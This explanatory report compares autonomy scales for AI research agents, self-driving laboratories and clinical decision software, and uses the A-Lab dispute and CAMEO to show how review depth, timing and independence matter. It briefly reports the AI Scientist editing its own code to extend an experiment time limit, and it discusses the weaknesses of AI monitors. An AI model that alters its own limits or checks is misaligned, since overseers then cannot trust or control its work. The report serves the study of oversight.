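# Matching human review to the autonomy of AI research agents

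## Research agents, dimensions of autonomy and kinds of oversight

A research agent is an AI system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Most research agents today use a large language model to turn a goal into a plan, and tools to search the literature, write and run code, control instruments or edit a manuscript. For example, a system that receives a data file and a question, picks a statistical test, runs it and then decides what to try next is a research agent. A chatbot that answers a question about statistics is not, because a person still decides every step. This definition follows *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, mostly in computing.

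Delegation to such agents has grown quickly, most visibly at the companies that build AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff first copied short pieces of code from a chatbot and later had agents write and edit entire files. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct course and approve the outputs. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between handing over the work, the review of the work, and the decisions about what to study and what to release. Companies have delegated the work most, followed by the review and then the decisions.

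The amount and kind of human review an agent's work needs depend on exactly what people have delegated to it. "Autonomous" and "human in the loop" are too coarse to describe that, so most of the terms below make finer distinctions within each.

### The stages of a delegated study

Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork for *The Oversight Fallacy* in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on a task from a study of whether light changes how fruit flies walk. The experimenters had filmed flies while a small LED went on and off, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions. This laboratory delegated only the analysis, but it is easy to imagine one that delegates the whole study.

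The agent would then begin with the question, proposing that light affects walking speed and judging that this is worth finding out. It would search the literature for earlier experiments and decide whether somebody has already answered the question. In the design stage it would fix the number of flies, the length of the light pulses and the controls. Execution means running the apparatus and the tracking software that converts video into coordinates. In the analysis the agent would compute an average speed for each fly, average those values across the group and compare the conditions. It would write the paper, which includes choosing which results to report. Finally it could review the manuscript as a journal referee would and call for another experiment. (An agent that referees a paper does not replace the person who checks the agent.)

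Each of these stages involves choices that a finished paper barely mentions. Passi and Singh point out that a phrase like "removed outliers" can cover a judgment about which measurements count as errors. They argue that people who use an agent delegate discretion as well as action, so the agent also chooses which procedure to follow. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect human researchers to stay central to framing problems, to critical judgment and to accountability, but this is a view about how research should develop, and nothing in the technology enforces it.

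### Autonomy as a choice separate from capability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers have it operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy however capable it is, and a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act and includes the tools an agent can reach. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

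Each of the five levels corresponds to a different role for the user. In the example that illustrates them, the agent, its tools and the request (for research on the use of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the user's part changes.

As an operator, the user plans and runs the project, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports or completes lines of code on request. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan and splits the work with it, perhaps keeping the hypotheses and data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent. The user can take over any part at any time. As a consultant, the user advises while the agent plans and carries out the work. The agent asks which literature to explore and whether the references look reliable, and the user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. As an approver, the user hears from the agent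 only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as using a password. As an observer, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

In the worked example of the approver role, the agent decides for itself which dataset to download and analyse, and turns to the approver when its analysis tool needs an access key. The choice of dataset may well determine the conclusion, but the approver may never see it because it neither blocks the agent nor looks dangerous. Approval rules written for security will tend not to cover decisions about method. Feng and colleagues recommend this role for work with many low-stakes decisions, which describes only some research tasks. In their scheme the "user" can be another AI agent, so the approver may not be a person.

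Other frameworks make the same separation. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the "Allowed Autonomy Level" of an application by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the levels of Feng and colleagues to regulated work and describes low autonomy as often being a deliberate way to enforce checkpoints, where the agent must stop until a person has reviewed its work.

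Papers use the term "autonomy" differently, though. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which its success rate clears a chosen threshold. This measures capability, so requiring approval before every command would not change the level as long as the approver changed nothing. Even Feng and colleagues rely on capability when they propose a way to measure autonomy. Their test starts an agent with no help, adds help each round until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns a level based on the help it needed. The result shows how much autonomy the agent could handle on those tasks, but somebody still has to decide how much to give it.

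Delays put pressure on that decision. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. The delay from each checkpoint is visible, while the errors it would have caught are much harder to count.

### From one scale to several

Scales for grading automation are older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank introduced a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the form that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts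 and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale combines separate questions. Levels 2 to 4 concern who generates and narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the system tells the person afterwards. A system can score high on one of these and low on another, so an agent that acts without permission but documents everything does not fit naturally at any single level.

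Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, partly addressed this problem by grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In the fly study, the camera and tracking software automate acquisition almost completely, but that does not make them an autonomous scientist. An agent that analyses the data and recommends a follow-up experiment, but cannot start it, rates high on analysis and low on action.

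SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, ties a level of automation to an "operational design domain", the conditions under which the system is designed to function. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives itself only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Permission for a research agent can be limited in the same way. A laboratory might let an agent analyse tracking data from one species and one camera set-up without approval of each step, with that permission lapsing when the camera changes.

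The autonomy of AI can also vary between tasks within one project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and web search, reports how nine core contributors rated the autonomy of AI in 11 kinds of development task. They rated experimentation and deployment at level 4 of 5, which means that the AI planned, executed and iterated within objectives set by people. They rated the design of the model's architecture and of its learning algorithm at level 2. These ratings are the team's impressions of its own workflow, but the two-level gap suggests that a single rating would not describe the whole project well.

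### Six dimensions and an autonomy profile

An autonomy profile describes an agent's autonomy on several separate dimensions instead of assigning a single numbered level. Five of the dimensions come from Ding and colleagues. Initiative concerns who chooses the problem and the next action. Judgment concerns who decides that a result is valid, new and sufficiently supported. Execution concerns whether the agent runs tools and experiments without approval of each step, and iteration concerns whether it revises its own hypotheses or methods in response to results.

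Their fifth axis is accountability, which covers whether an agent's developers disclose traces, random seeds, prompts and human interventions. A trace is the full record of an agent's actions, tool calls, intermediate outputs and code. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so that someone else can repeat the run. Disclosure is a clearer name for this axis, since accountability usually refers to who must answer for a mistake. The axis measures how much of the work, including discarded attempts, is open to inspection. It does not describe the agent's freedom, but it belongs in the profile because it limits what any reviewer can check.

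From these axes Ding and colleagues build a set of levels:

- L0: the system only assists.
- L1: the model can search and write code, but a person drives the work.
- L2: the agent completes one bounded stage by itself.
- L3: the agent chains several stages, from idea to report.
- L4: the agent feeds its results back to shape its next step.
- L5: the agent does open-ended research. Ding and colleagues regard this level as an aspiration and place no system in it.

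They divide L4 by what the feedback achieves. In a mechanical loop, the agent re-runs or re-fits something to improve an internal score. In a validated loop, it revises a scientific hypothesis against an external check, which is a test the agent does not control, such as a physical measurement, a proof checker or data it never saw.

A sixth dimension is run length, the amount of work an agent does between human checks. It has a precedent in robotics, where autonomy commonly means the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator, as Feng and colleagues note. The execution axis does not capture run length, since two agents may both run experiments without approval of each step, but one stops every evening for a person to read its notes while the other continues for a month.

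Hours are a poor unit for run length, because agents work fast and in parallel. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The number of decisions an agent has made since a human last checked its work is probably more informative, although harder to obtain. If a supervisor meets with an agent weekly and a new version works twice as fast, the run length measured in decisions doubles even though the review policy hasn't changed.

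Ding and colleagues place both The AI Scientist and CAMEO at L4, although the two systems have different profiles. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024, generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it automatically. CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020 that predates agents based on language models, chooses its next experiment based on its measurements so far. The run-length entries are inferred from the points at which Ding and colleagues record human involvement.

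| Dimension | The AI Scientist | CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | A person supplies a topic and a code template; the system generates the ideas | A person supplies the topic; the system selects the next experiment |
| Judgment | An automated reviewer scores the paper | Physical measurements decide |
| Execution | No approval of each step | A person approves each step |
| Iteration | Mechanical: an internal score triggers the next attempt | Validated: a measurement drives the next experiment |
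| Disclosure | Code, prompts, seeds and traces | None of these |
| Run length | From topic to finished paper | One step |

Requiring the same form of review for every L4 system would suit neither The AI Scientist nor CAMEO. The AI Scientist produces plenty of material for a reviewer to inspect, and this inspection is necessary because nothing outside the system has tested the result. CAMEO has a person and a measuring instrument involved at every step, but an outsider who doubts the published result has little material to check.

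Levels are also hard to assign consistently. When a second coder independently labelled ten of the systems, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level for only half of them, compared with 90% agreement on which artifacts the developers had released. The second coder read only abstracts, so the true reliability may be better. Schemes also define their levels differently, so "level 4" can mean a closed feedback loop, a user who only approves, or an AI that plans and executes within set objectives.

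### What oversight has to catch, and its four parts

A methodological failure is a flaw in design, analysis or reporting that makes a conclusion unsupported even though the work ran to completion. It is harder to notice than a crash, which stops the program and leaves an error message or a missing file. In the fly study, the agent produced a result that the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The output file was tidy, and its numbers fell within the tolerance that the laboratory had set around the known answer. The researchers discovered only by reconstructing the run that the agent had skipped the averages for individual flies and used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the true mean.

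Another task in the same laboratory, labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air, risked a subtler error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible. Agents can also suppress visible failures. When experiments exceeded a time limit during tests of the AI Scientist, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

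Oversight intensity is how often, how deeply, how early and how independently people review an agent's work. These four can vary separately. For example, a person who clicks "approve" on every command reviews often but with almost no depth.

Review frequency is the human counterpart to an agent's run length, and checkpoints are the usual way to set it. Review depth ranges from glancing at the final number, through reading the code, to working through the trace or repeating the analysis. The stand-in fly passed a glance at the final number but failed a reading of the code. Depth depends on more than the reviewer's effort. Passi and Singh argue that reviewers can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can observe what it does and have real control over it. They also argue that builders tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation.

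Passi and Singh distinguish three practices by timing: steering before a run, when people set the agent's task, limits and permissions; monitoring during the run; and auditing after it. They find that research and products lean heavily towards auditing, which can come too late to prevent damage. Early review can take little effort if it checks the right thing. In the leg-labelling task, the lead researcher first checked a simple plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong and the later steps aren't worth reading.

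Independence is how separate the reviewer is from the agent. An agent's own explanation of its actions offers very little independence, and Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A second AI model may be more independent, but Pistillo and colleagues caution that AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch. External checks are the most independent, but they cannot replace depth. In the fly task, the faulty analysis passed an external check against the known answer, because checking a result does not test the steps that produced it.

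Two tendencies in reviewers can make a review less thorough even when the schedule of checkpoints stays the same. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely after coming to expect it to work. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A complacent reviewer of the fly study would not open the trace. A biased one might open it, notice that all the speeds came from one fly, and accept the agent's comment that this fly was representative. Passi and Singh expect complacency to be worse with highly reliable agents, whose rare failures are harder to notice.

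## Autonomy levels in automated laboratories

Laboratories that use robots had to decide how much to leave to machines well before language-model agents existed, and they have produced several scales of autonomy. The scales mostly concern self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the next experiment based on earlier results and automated equipment carries it out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes this work as a loop. The software starts from a model of current knowledge, selects an experiment and translates it into instructions for the equipment. The equipment runs the experiment and measures the outcome, and the software analyses the data, updates its model and selects again.

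King helped build two early machines of this kind. Adam, whose discoveries appeared in 2009, generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robots. Eve, reported in 2015, screened compounds for drug discovery. People later confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments, according to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*. The loop has no built-in step for such confirmation, so each laboratory has to decide where to involve people.

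### Automation and autonomy

*Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) defines automation as making a process happen without human intervention, and autonomy as using feedback and adaptive decisions to give a system some control over how it acts. A robot that pipettes the same volumes every night from a fixed script is automated but not autonomous. A platform can also be autonomous without being fully automated, if it leaves some steps to people.

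Canty and colleagues' own platform searches for small dye-like molecules. It predicts promising ones, plans and runs the syntheses, measures the products and updates its predictions. Researchers give it goals instead of exact instructions, and during a run its software can change which operations it performs, in what order and for how long. If some reactions in a batch succeed, for example, it can add a step to isolate each product. Canty and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the platform less transparent, since the completed workflow may differ substantially from the one its designer proposed.

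A laboratory's level of autonomy affects when its work can be reviewed. If a process is fully scripted, a reviewer can read the script in advance and may afterward need only a log of which steps passed or failed. If the system can rewrite the workflow, the method it uses may differ from the approved plan, so somebody has to read a detailed record of what ran.

### Three scales compared

*Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) adapts the levels of driving automation to laboratories that engineer organisms. *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) bases its scale on a survey of materials researchers with 102 responses. King's scale is the most recent and covers science in general. All three scales run from 0 to 5, and the table lists the person's role at each level.

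| Level | Beal and Rogers | Hung and colleagues | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does essentially all the work | Works without automation | Formulates the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Carefully sets up each task for equipment such as a pipetting robot | Does most of the experiment, with isolated automated instruments | Defines one task, supplies the inputs and interprets the result |
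| 2 | Runs the work with proactive help, such as software that checks for common problems | Connects the automated steps and remains responsible for interpretation and decisions | Controls the programme and intervenes repeatedly to select, transfer or approve |
| 3 | Handles anomalies and returns when a batch is complete | Steps in only as necessary, for example to refill a chemical | Sets the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
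| 4 | Interprets data in light of the goals and adjusts the plans | Steps in only as necessary | Sets broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Sets goals and receives results | Steps in only as necessary | Stays out of the discovery process |

The scales agree best at level 3, where the machine closes the loop and runs several cycles by itself. At level 4, Beal and Rogers still have a person interpret the data and adjust the plan, whereas King's system integrates the results and communicates the conclusions itself.

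A low autonomy level doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the conclusions, either. Hung and colleagues grade five activities: running the experiment, analysing data, interpreting it, deciding what to do next, and passing information between steps. To reach a given overall level, a laboratory needs a minimum amount of automation in all five. They place a project on battery charging at L2 even though software did all the analysis, interpretation and decision making, because people had to put the cells into the testing machine, start and stop it, and decide when the experiment was complete. Those people were present throughout, but these tasks did not involve reviewing the analysis.

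In the survey, only 26% of those who answered the question were comfortable with automating their whole workflow. The others wanted to keep tasks such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data. One respondent worried that automation would hide "trends/irregularities that do not appear in the fully processed dataset", which is a reason to review intermediate steps as well as final results. Respondents who called themselves experts in laboratory automation had no concerns about trusting it, while non-experts wanted to keep a manual way of validating it. Hung and colleagues recruited through email and social media, so these preferences may not represent the field.

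According to R&D World, a framework in the journal *SLAS Technology* uses two dimensions instead of one: the kind of work (method, analysis or hypothesis) and the degree of automation (assistance, partial or complete). It can describe a laboratory that fully automates its data analysis but uses software only to assist with hypotheses. This is closer to an autonomy profile, although the framework does not record disclosure or run length separately.

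Most working laboratories remain low on the scales. Hung and colleagues put discovery-focused materials laboratories mostly at L0 to L2, with a few entering L3. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, place most automation of bioprocesses, which use living cells to make products, at levels 1 to 2. They attribute this to experimental uncertainty, safety, regulation and the difficulty of moving from small vessels to industrial ones. They expect hybrid laboratories, in which a few core processes operate at levels 3 to 5 and people do much of the surrounding work. But Alexander Tobias, a researcher formerly at the non-profit MITRE, told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers may be approaching level 5.

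### What the levels leave open about review

None of the three scales specifies who should check a result, how often, or against what evidence. Beal and Rogers come closest to a schedule, with a person returning for anomalies and at the end of each batch. But a batch could contain ten experiments or ten thousand, and the system can call someone only for anomalies it recognises. At King's level 4, people specify review points, but the scale doesn't define how many there should be or what should happen at them.

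King states that the levels don't measure quality, since a level 3 system can make an important discovery and a level 5 system can produce trivial or wrong work. King wants developers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability, risk and several other properties. This seems right, but it means that a review requirement cannot be based on the level alone. Two laboratories at level 3 might need very different amounts of checking if one has a long record of correct results and the other has just changed its instruments.

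More specific requirements accompany the scales. King proposes that every scientific claim carry a machine-readable record of the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, the analyses, the remaining uncertainty, and which contributions came from people. The *SLAS Technology* framework calls for human validation at every transition in the design-build-test-learn cycle. This sets when people must check the work, but a laboratory would still have to define what counts as validation.

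For regulated laboratories, Helleckes and colleagues recommend a design that states when the system may act and when it may only suggest, enforces a human checkpoint whenever a measurement falls outside the expected range, and logs what the system measured, proposed and executed. The checkpoint is attractive because it focuses human review on unusual cases, but it will miss any error that produces a normal-looking number. The best-known dispute about a self-driving laboratory concerned errors of roughly this kind.

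### A-Lab and the identification of its compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days in which the lab tested 353 recipes for a list of target compounds. The targets came from a database of materials whose stability researchers had calculated. An algorithm narrowed the candidates to those that should survive in air, and the team picked the ones whose ingredients it could easily get.

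From there, most of the work ran without people. Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five initial recipes for each target. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it into an X-ray diffractometer. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another algorithm used the reactions observed so far to suggest a new recipe. People loaded the starting powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with equipment faults.

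Software also identified the compounds in each sample. X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. For each target, the team trained a neural network on patterns simulated from the target's calculated structure and from known compounds with the same elements. A hundred variants of the network then made predictions for the sample, and the share that agreed was a measure of confidence. A second program checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. People took over the analysis when the automated fit was poor.

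*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, as the paper was first titled, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the samples in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new.

Their most common objection concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. In a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random. The database of targets contained only ordered structures, but many had a known disordered counterpart with a very similar diffraction pattern. One target was an ordered oxide of tin, antimony and lead. Leeman and colleagues showed that the data fitted a disordered compound from the 1980s mixed with ordinary tin oxide. (The compound is a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment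 that the ancient Egyptians used.)

Among 36 samples that Szymanski and colleagues had classed as full successes for the A-Lab, Leeman and colleagues found no evidence for the claimed ordering in 24 and very poor fits in 18. In eight, the structure used for the fit was not the one predicted, and three compounds were already in the standard database. Some samples had several of these problems, and only one had none. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots and do not present their own fits as definitive, but their main objection doesn't depend on the exact fits. A good match to the target was not enough, because Szymanski and colleagues also needed to show that the data ruled out known compounds.

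Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, responded to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but he explained that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In January 2026, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The re-analysis supported the software in 36 of 40 reported successes (a different set from the 36 above) and was inconclusive for the other four. The team dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

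The correction withdraws the novelty claim but defends most of the syntheses. These positions are compatible with much of the critique, because the corrected paper counts a partially disordered version of the target as a success. Still, the manual re-analysis checked whether any known compound could explain the peaks instead, as Leeman and colleagues had asked.

On the scales of King and of Beal and Rogers, the A-Lab would be at about level 3. A reviewer who knew this would still not have known to run that test. The robots had worked as intended, and a disordered compound that resembles the target may not trigger a warning. The existing checkpoint for poor fits evidently didn't prevent the problem. The claims needed a deeper check by someone who knew the chemical literature, before publication at the latest.

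The A-Lab's alarms are still best suited to physical faults. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a graduate student gets an alert when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, and can inspect the laboratory through its cameras from bed. Such an alert does not show whether the software has identified the compound correctly.

### CAMEO and the choice of measurement

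CAMEO had the narrower task of finding one mixture of germanium, antimony and tellurium on a wafer with 177 spots, each containing a different mixture (Kusne, Yu and colleagues, 2020, *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*). The target was the mixture whose optical properties changed most between its crystalline form and its disordered, glass-like form, which would make it useful for optical memory.

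In each cycle, the algorithm predicted the structure and optical properties across the wafer, estimated the uncertainty of its predictions, and chose the next spot. It then measured that spot with intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Meanwhile, an expert worked out the optical change for the same spot from earlier measurements. The algorithm used both results to choose the next spot. CAMEO found the best mixture in 19 cycles and about 10 hours, whereas measuring every spot would have taken more than 90 hours.

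Kusne and colleagues describe the expert here as a person who performs a calculation that the system could not, and who may also offer guidance. This kept the expert close to the data but did not require them to approve each choice, so the role differs a little from how Ding and colleagues code it, as approval of each step.

In both laboratories, an X-ray measurement helped select the next experiment, but the measurements tested CAMEO's final claim more directly than the A-Lab's. A physical measurement is a strong external check on a claim only if it would have come out differently had the claim been false. CAMEO's claim was that one spot had the largest optical change, and the team tested this by analysing all the other spots afterwards. The winning mixture showed about three times the change of a standard memory material. The team reproduced its properties on several wafers and built a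 device that survived 30,000 switching cycles. The A-Lab's claim was that a powder had a particular, previously unknown structure, and X-ray diffraction alone often could not distinguish that structure from a known one.

### What carries over to computational research agents

Limiting a system to a bounded domain carries over fairly well from laboratories to computational agents. The A-Lab handled only certain classes of air-stable compounds, and CAMEO could choose only among 177 spots on a wafer. An organisation can similarly restrict an agent to approved datasets, tools and types of analysis. The boundary is easier to cross in software. CAMEO could not measure a mixture that wasn't on the wafer, but an agent with internet access can download another dataset in seconds unless something blocks it.

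Interlocks, which prevent an action until a condition holds, also have software equivalents. The scheduler that Canty and colleagues built simulates where every item on the platform will be and holds back any task that would cause gridlock. A computational interlock could keep the test data locked until the agent has finalized its analysis plan, or halt a run if the number of observations changes unexpectedly. It would have to be beyond the agent's control, given that the AI Scientist tried to edit its own time limit. Laboratory interlocks mostly protect equipment and samples, so copying them would do little for the validity of conclusions, which would need interlocks designed for that purpose.

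Physical measurement transfers least well from automated laboratories to computational agents. King remarks that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive the scientist. A computational agent may write the code that generates its data, choose the score and then calculate it, so a mistake in one step can affect all the others. In some fields, proof checkers and data that the agent never saw can replace physical measurement. An agent that re-analyses an existing dataset may have no such check until somebody collects more data. Another option is to connect the agent to a laboratory. Scientific American describes an OpenAI agent that ran more than 36,000 reactions on equipment from Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

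Physical experiments are also slow, which limits how much can go wrong between human checks. The A-Lab ran 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, few enough for a specialist to look at each diffraction pattern. A computational agent could try that many analyses within minutes and report the one that worked best.

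## How clinical decision support ties autonomy to review

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or advice about a patient's care. Simple versions warn a doctor that two drugs interact or that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test. Others rank possible treatments, estimate the risk of a heart attack or mark suspicious areas on a scan. A clinician usually makes the decision, but a few systems now reach a diagnosis by themselves.

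The laboratory scales describe autonomy but don't specify what review it should lead to. In medicine, how software is classified can affect whether its maker needs a regulator's permission to sell it, how a clinic bills for it and who is liable for its mistakes. The rules on permission, billing and liability each depend on only part of an autonomy profile, and not all on the same part.

### Advice that a clinician can check

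The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, however, a law called the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision support. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, exempt software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments, such as a heart trace.
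- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions remains a device and may need FDA's permission before sale.

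FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by stating who should use the software and for which patients, identifying its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient.

Two of FDA's worked examples differ mainly in what they disclose. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographics. It directs the clinician to the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that most closely match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. FDA regards only the second program as a device, although its rankings might be just as accurate.

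Clinicians can use disclosed information only if they have time to review it, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition on independent review. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. The agency also considers the level of automation, because it expects automation bias to increase when people must act quickly.

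FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. The National Law Review explained that time-critical software had previously failed the condition about supporting a clinician's judgment. The first revision removed most of that language and made time pressure part of the condition on independent review, but it left at least one contrary passage, perhaps by oversight. The second revision, on 29 January, deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions, although several examples still cite both conditions.

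Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* also reports that FDA now more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation. FDA will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This probably makes independent review more important, since the clinician has no alternatives on the screen to compare with the recommendation.

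The exemption has a gap, however, because FDA considers whether the software makes review possible but does not require evidence that clinicians carry it out. It mentions only that some developers may need to run usability tests. Experiments in which wrong AI advice misled clinicians suggest that they can fail to review advice even when the software makes review possible. The exemption also depends on more than reviewability, as software that analyses an image is a device no matter how well it explains its conclusions.

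### The seriousness of the condition and the weight of the output

FDA's exemption either applies or doesn't, but the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, proposed a graded scheme in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The scheme assigns software to one of four categories based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to decisions about care. Category IV has the highest potential impact.

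| What the output does | In a non-serious condition | In a serious condition | In a critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

An output "treats or diagnoses" if it leads to immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" management if it only supplies options or background. Software that distinguishes a stroke caused by a blockage from one caused by bleeding is in category IV, because the two need different treatment and doctors must choose quickly. A program that analyses heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm is in category II. One that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I.

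The possibility of review affects the category indirectly, through how IMDRF classifies the condition. Under its definitions, users can normally detect a wrong recommendation when the condition is serious, but may not have enough time when it is critical. If lay people will use the software for a serious condition without support from specialists, IMDRF treats the condition as critical. Software for several conditions takes the highest category that applies, and its maker must reassess the category when the intended use changes. The transparency of the inputs does not affect the category, although IMDRF considers it important for safety and FDA's exemption depends on it.

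IMDRF and FDA can also judge the same software differently. Both discuss a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from food, blood glucose and expected activity. IMDRF places it in category II, partly because treatment is not normally time-critical for avoiding death or lasting harm. FDA calls the decision time-critical and notes that the program is not for health professionals. Both positions may be defensible, since IMDRF considers how quickly harm could follow and FDA considers whether there is time to check the advice. Anyone who borrows these rules for research would have to define "time-critical" carefully.

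IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds four degrees of autonomy, which the grid does not grade. A user considers the output of non-autonomous software before deciding. Supervised software affects care without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in some cases, for example by clearing normal findings and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. Fully autonomous software affects care without user intervention.

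IMDRF separately grades how well users can evaluate the software's logic and whether the software can retrain itself. These are close to the dimensions of an autonomy profile, but IMDRF offers them as features to describe when assessing risk and does not attach a category or an amount of review to either.

### What happens if the doctor does nothing

The American Medical Association classifies software by the work it leaves for the doctor. Its classes are in an appendix to *Current Procedural Terminology*, the codes US clinics use for billing. Assistive software detects relevant data, and augmentative software also analyses or measures it. With both, a doctor has to interpret the output and write the report. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor being involved at the time.

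The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels:

- Level I: the software offers options for diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must act to implement them.
- Level II: the software initiates the diagnosis or treatment, but it alerts a doctor, who has an opportunity to override it.
- Level III: the software initiates the diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it.

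The software could be equally accurate at all three levels, but a doctor who ignores its output delays the patient's care at level I and allows a mistaken treatment to go ahead at level III. Sheridan and Verplank's scale includes a similar distinction between a computer that waits for approval and one that acts and then informs the person.

Classifying a whole product this way can be awkward because one product may perform several tasks. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, therefore assigns each task a level from L0 to L5. In a system for placing dental implants, for example, an L2 image-analysis component proposes anatomical boundaries and a dentist confirms them. Once the dentist has approved the surgical plan, an L3 robotic component guides the drill along the approved path while the dentist watches and can interrupt. The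 L2 component mainly requires evidence that its analysis is accurate, whereas the L3 component also requires reliable interruption, supervision and an audit trail.

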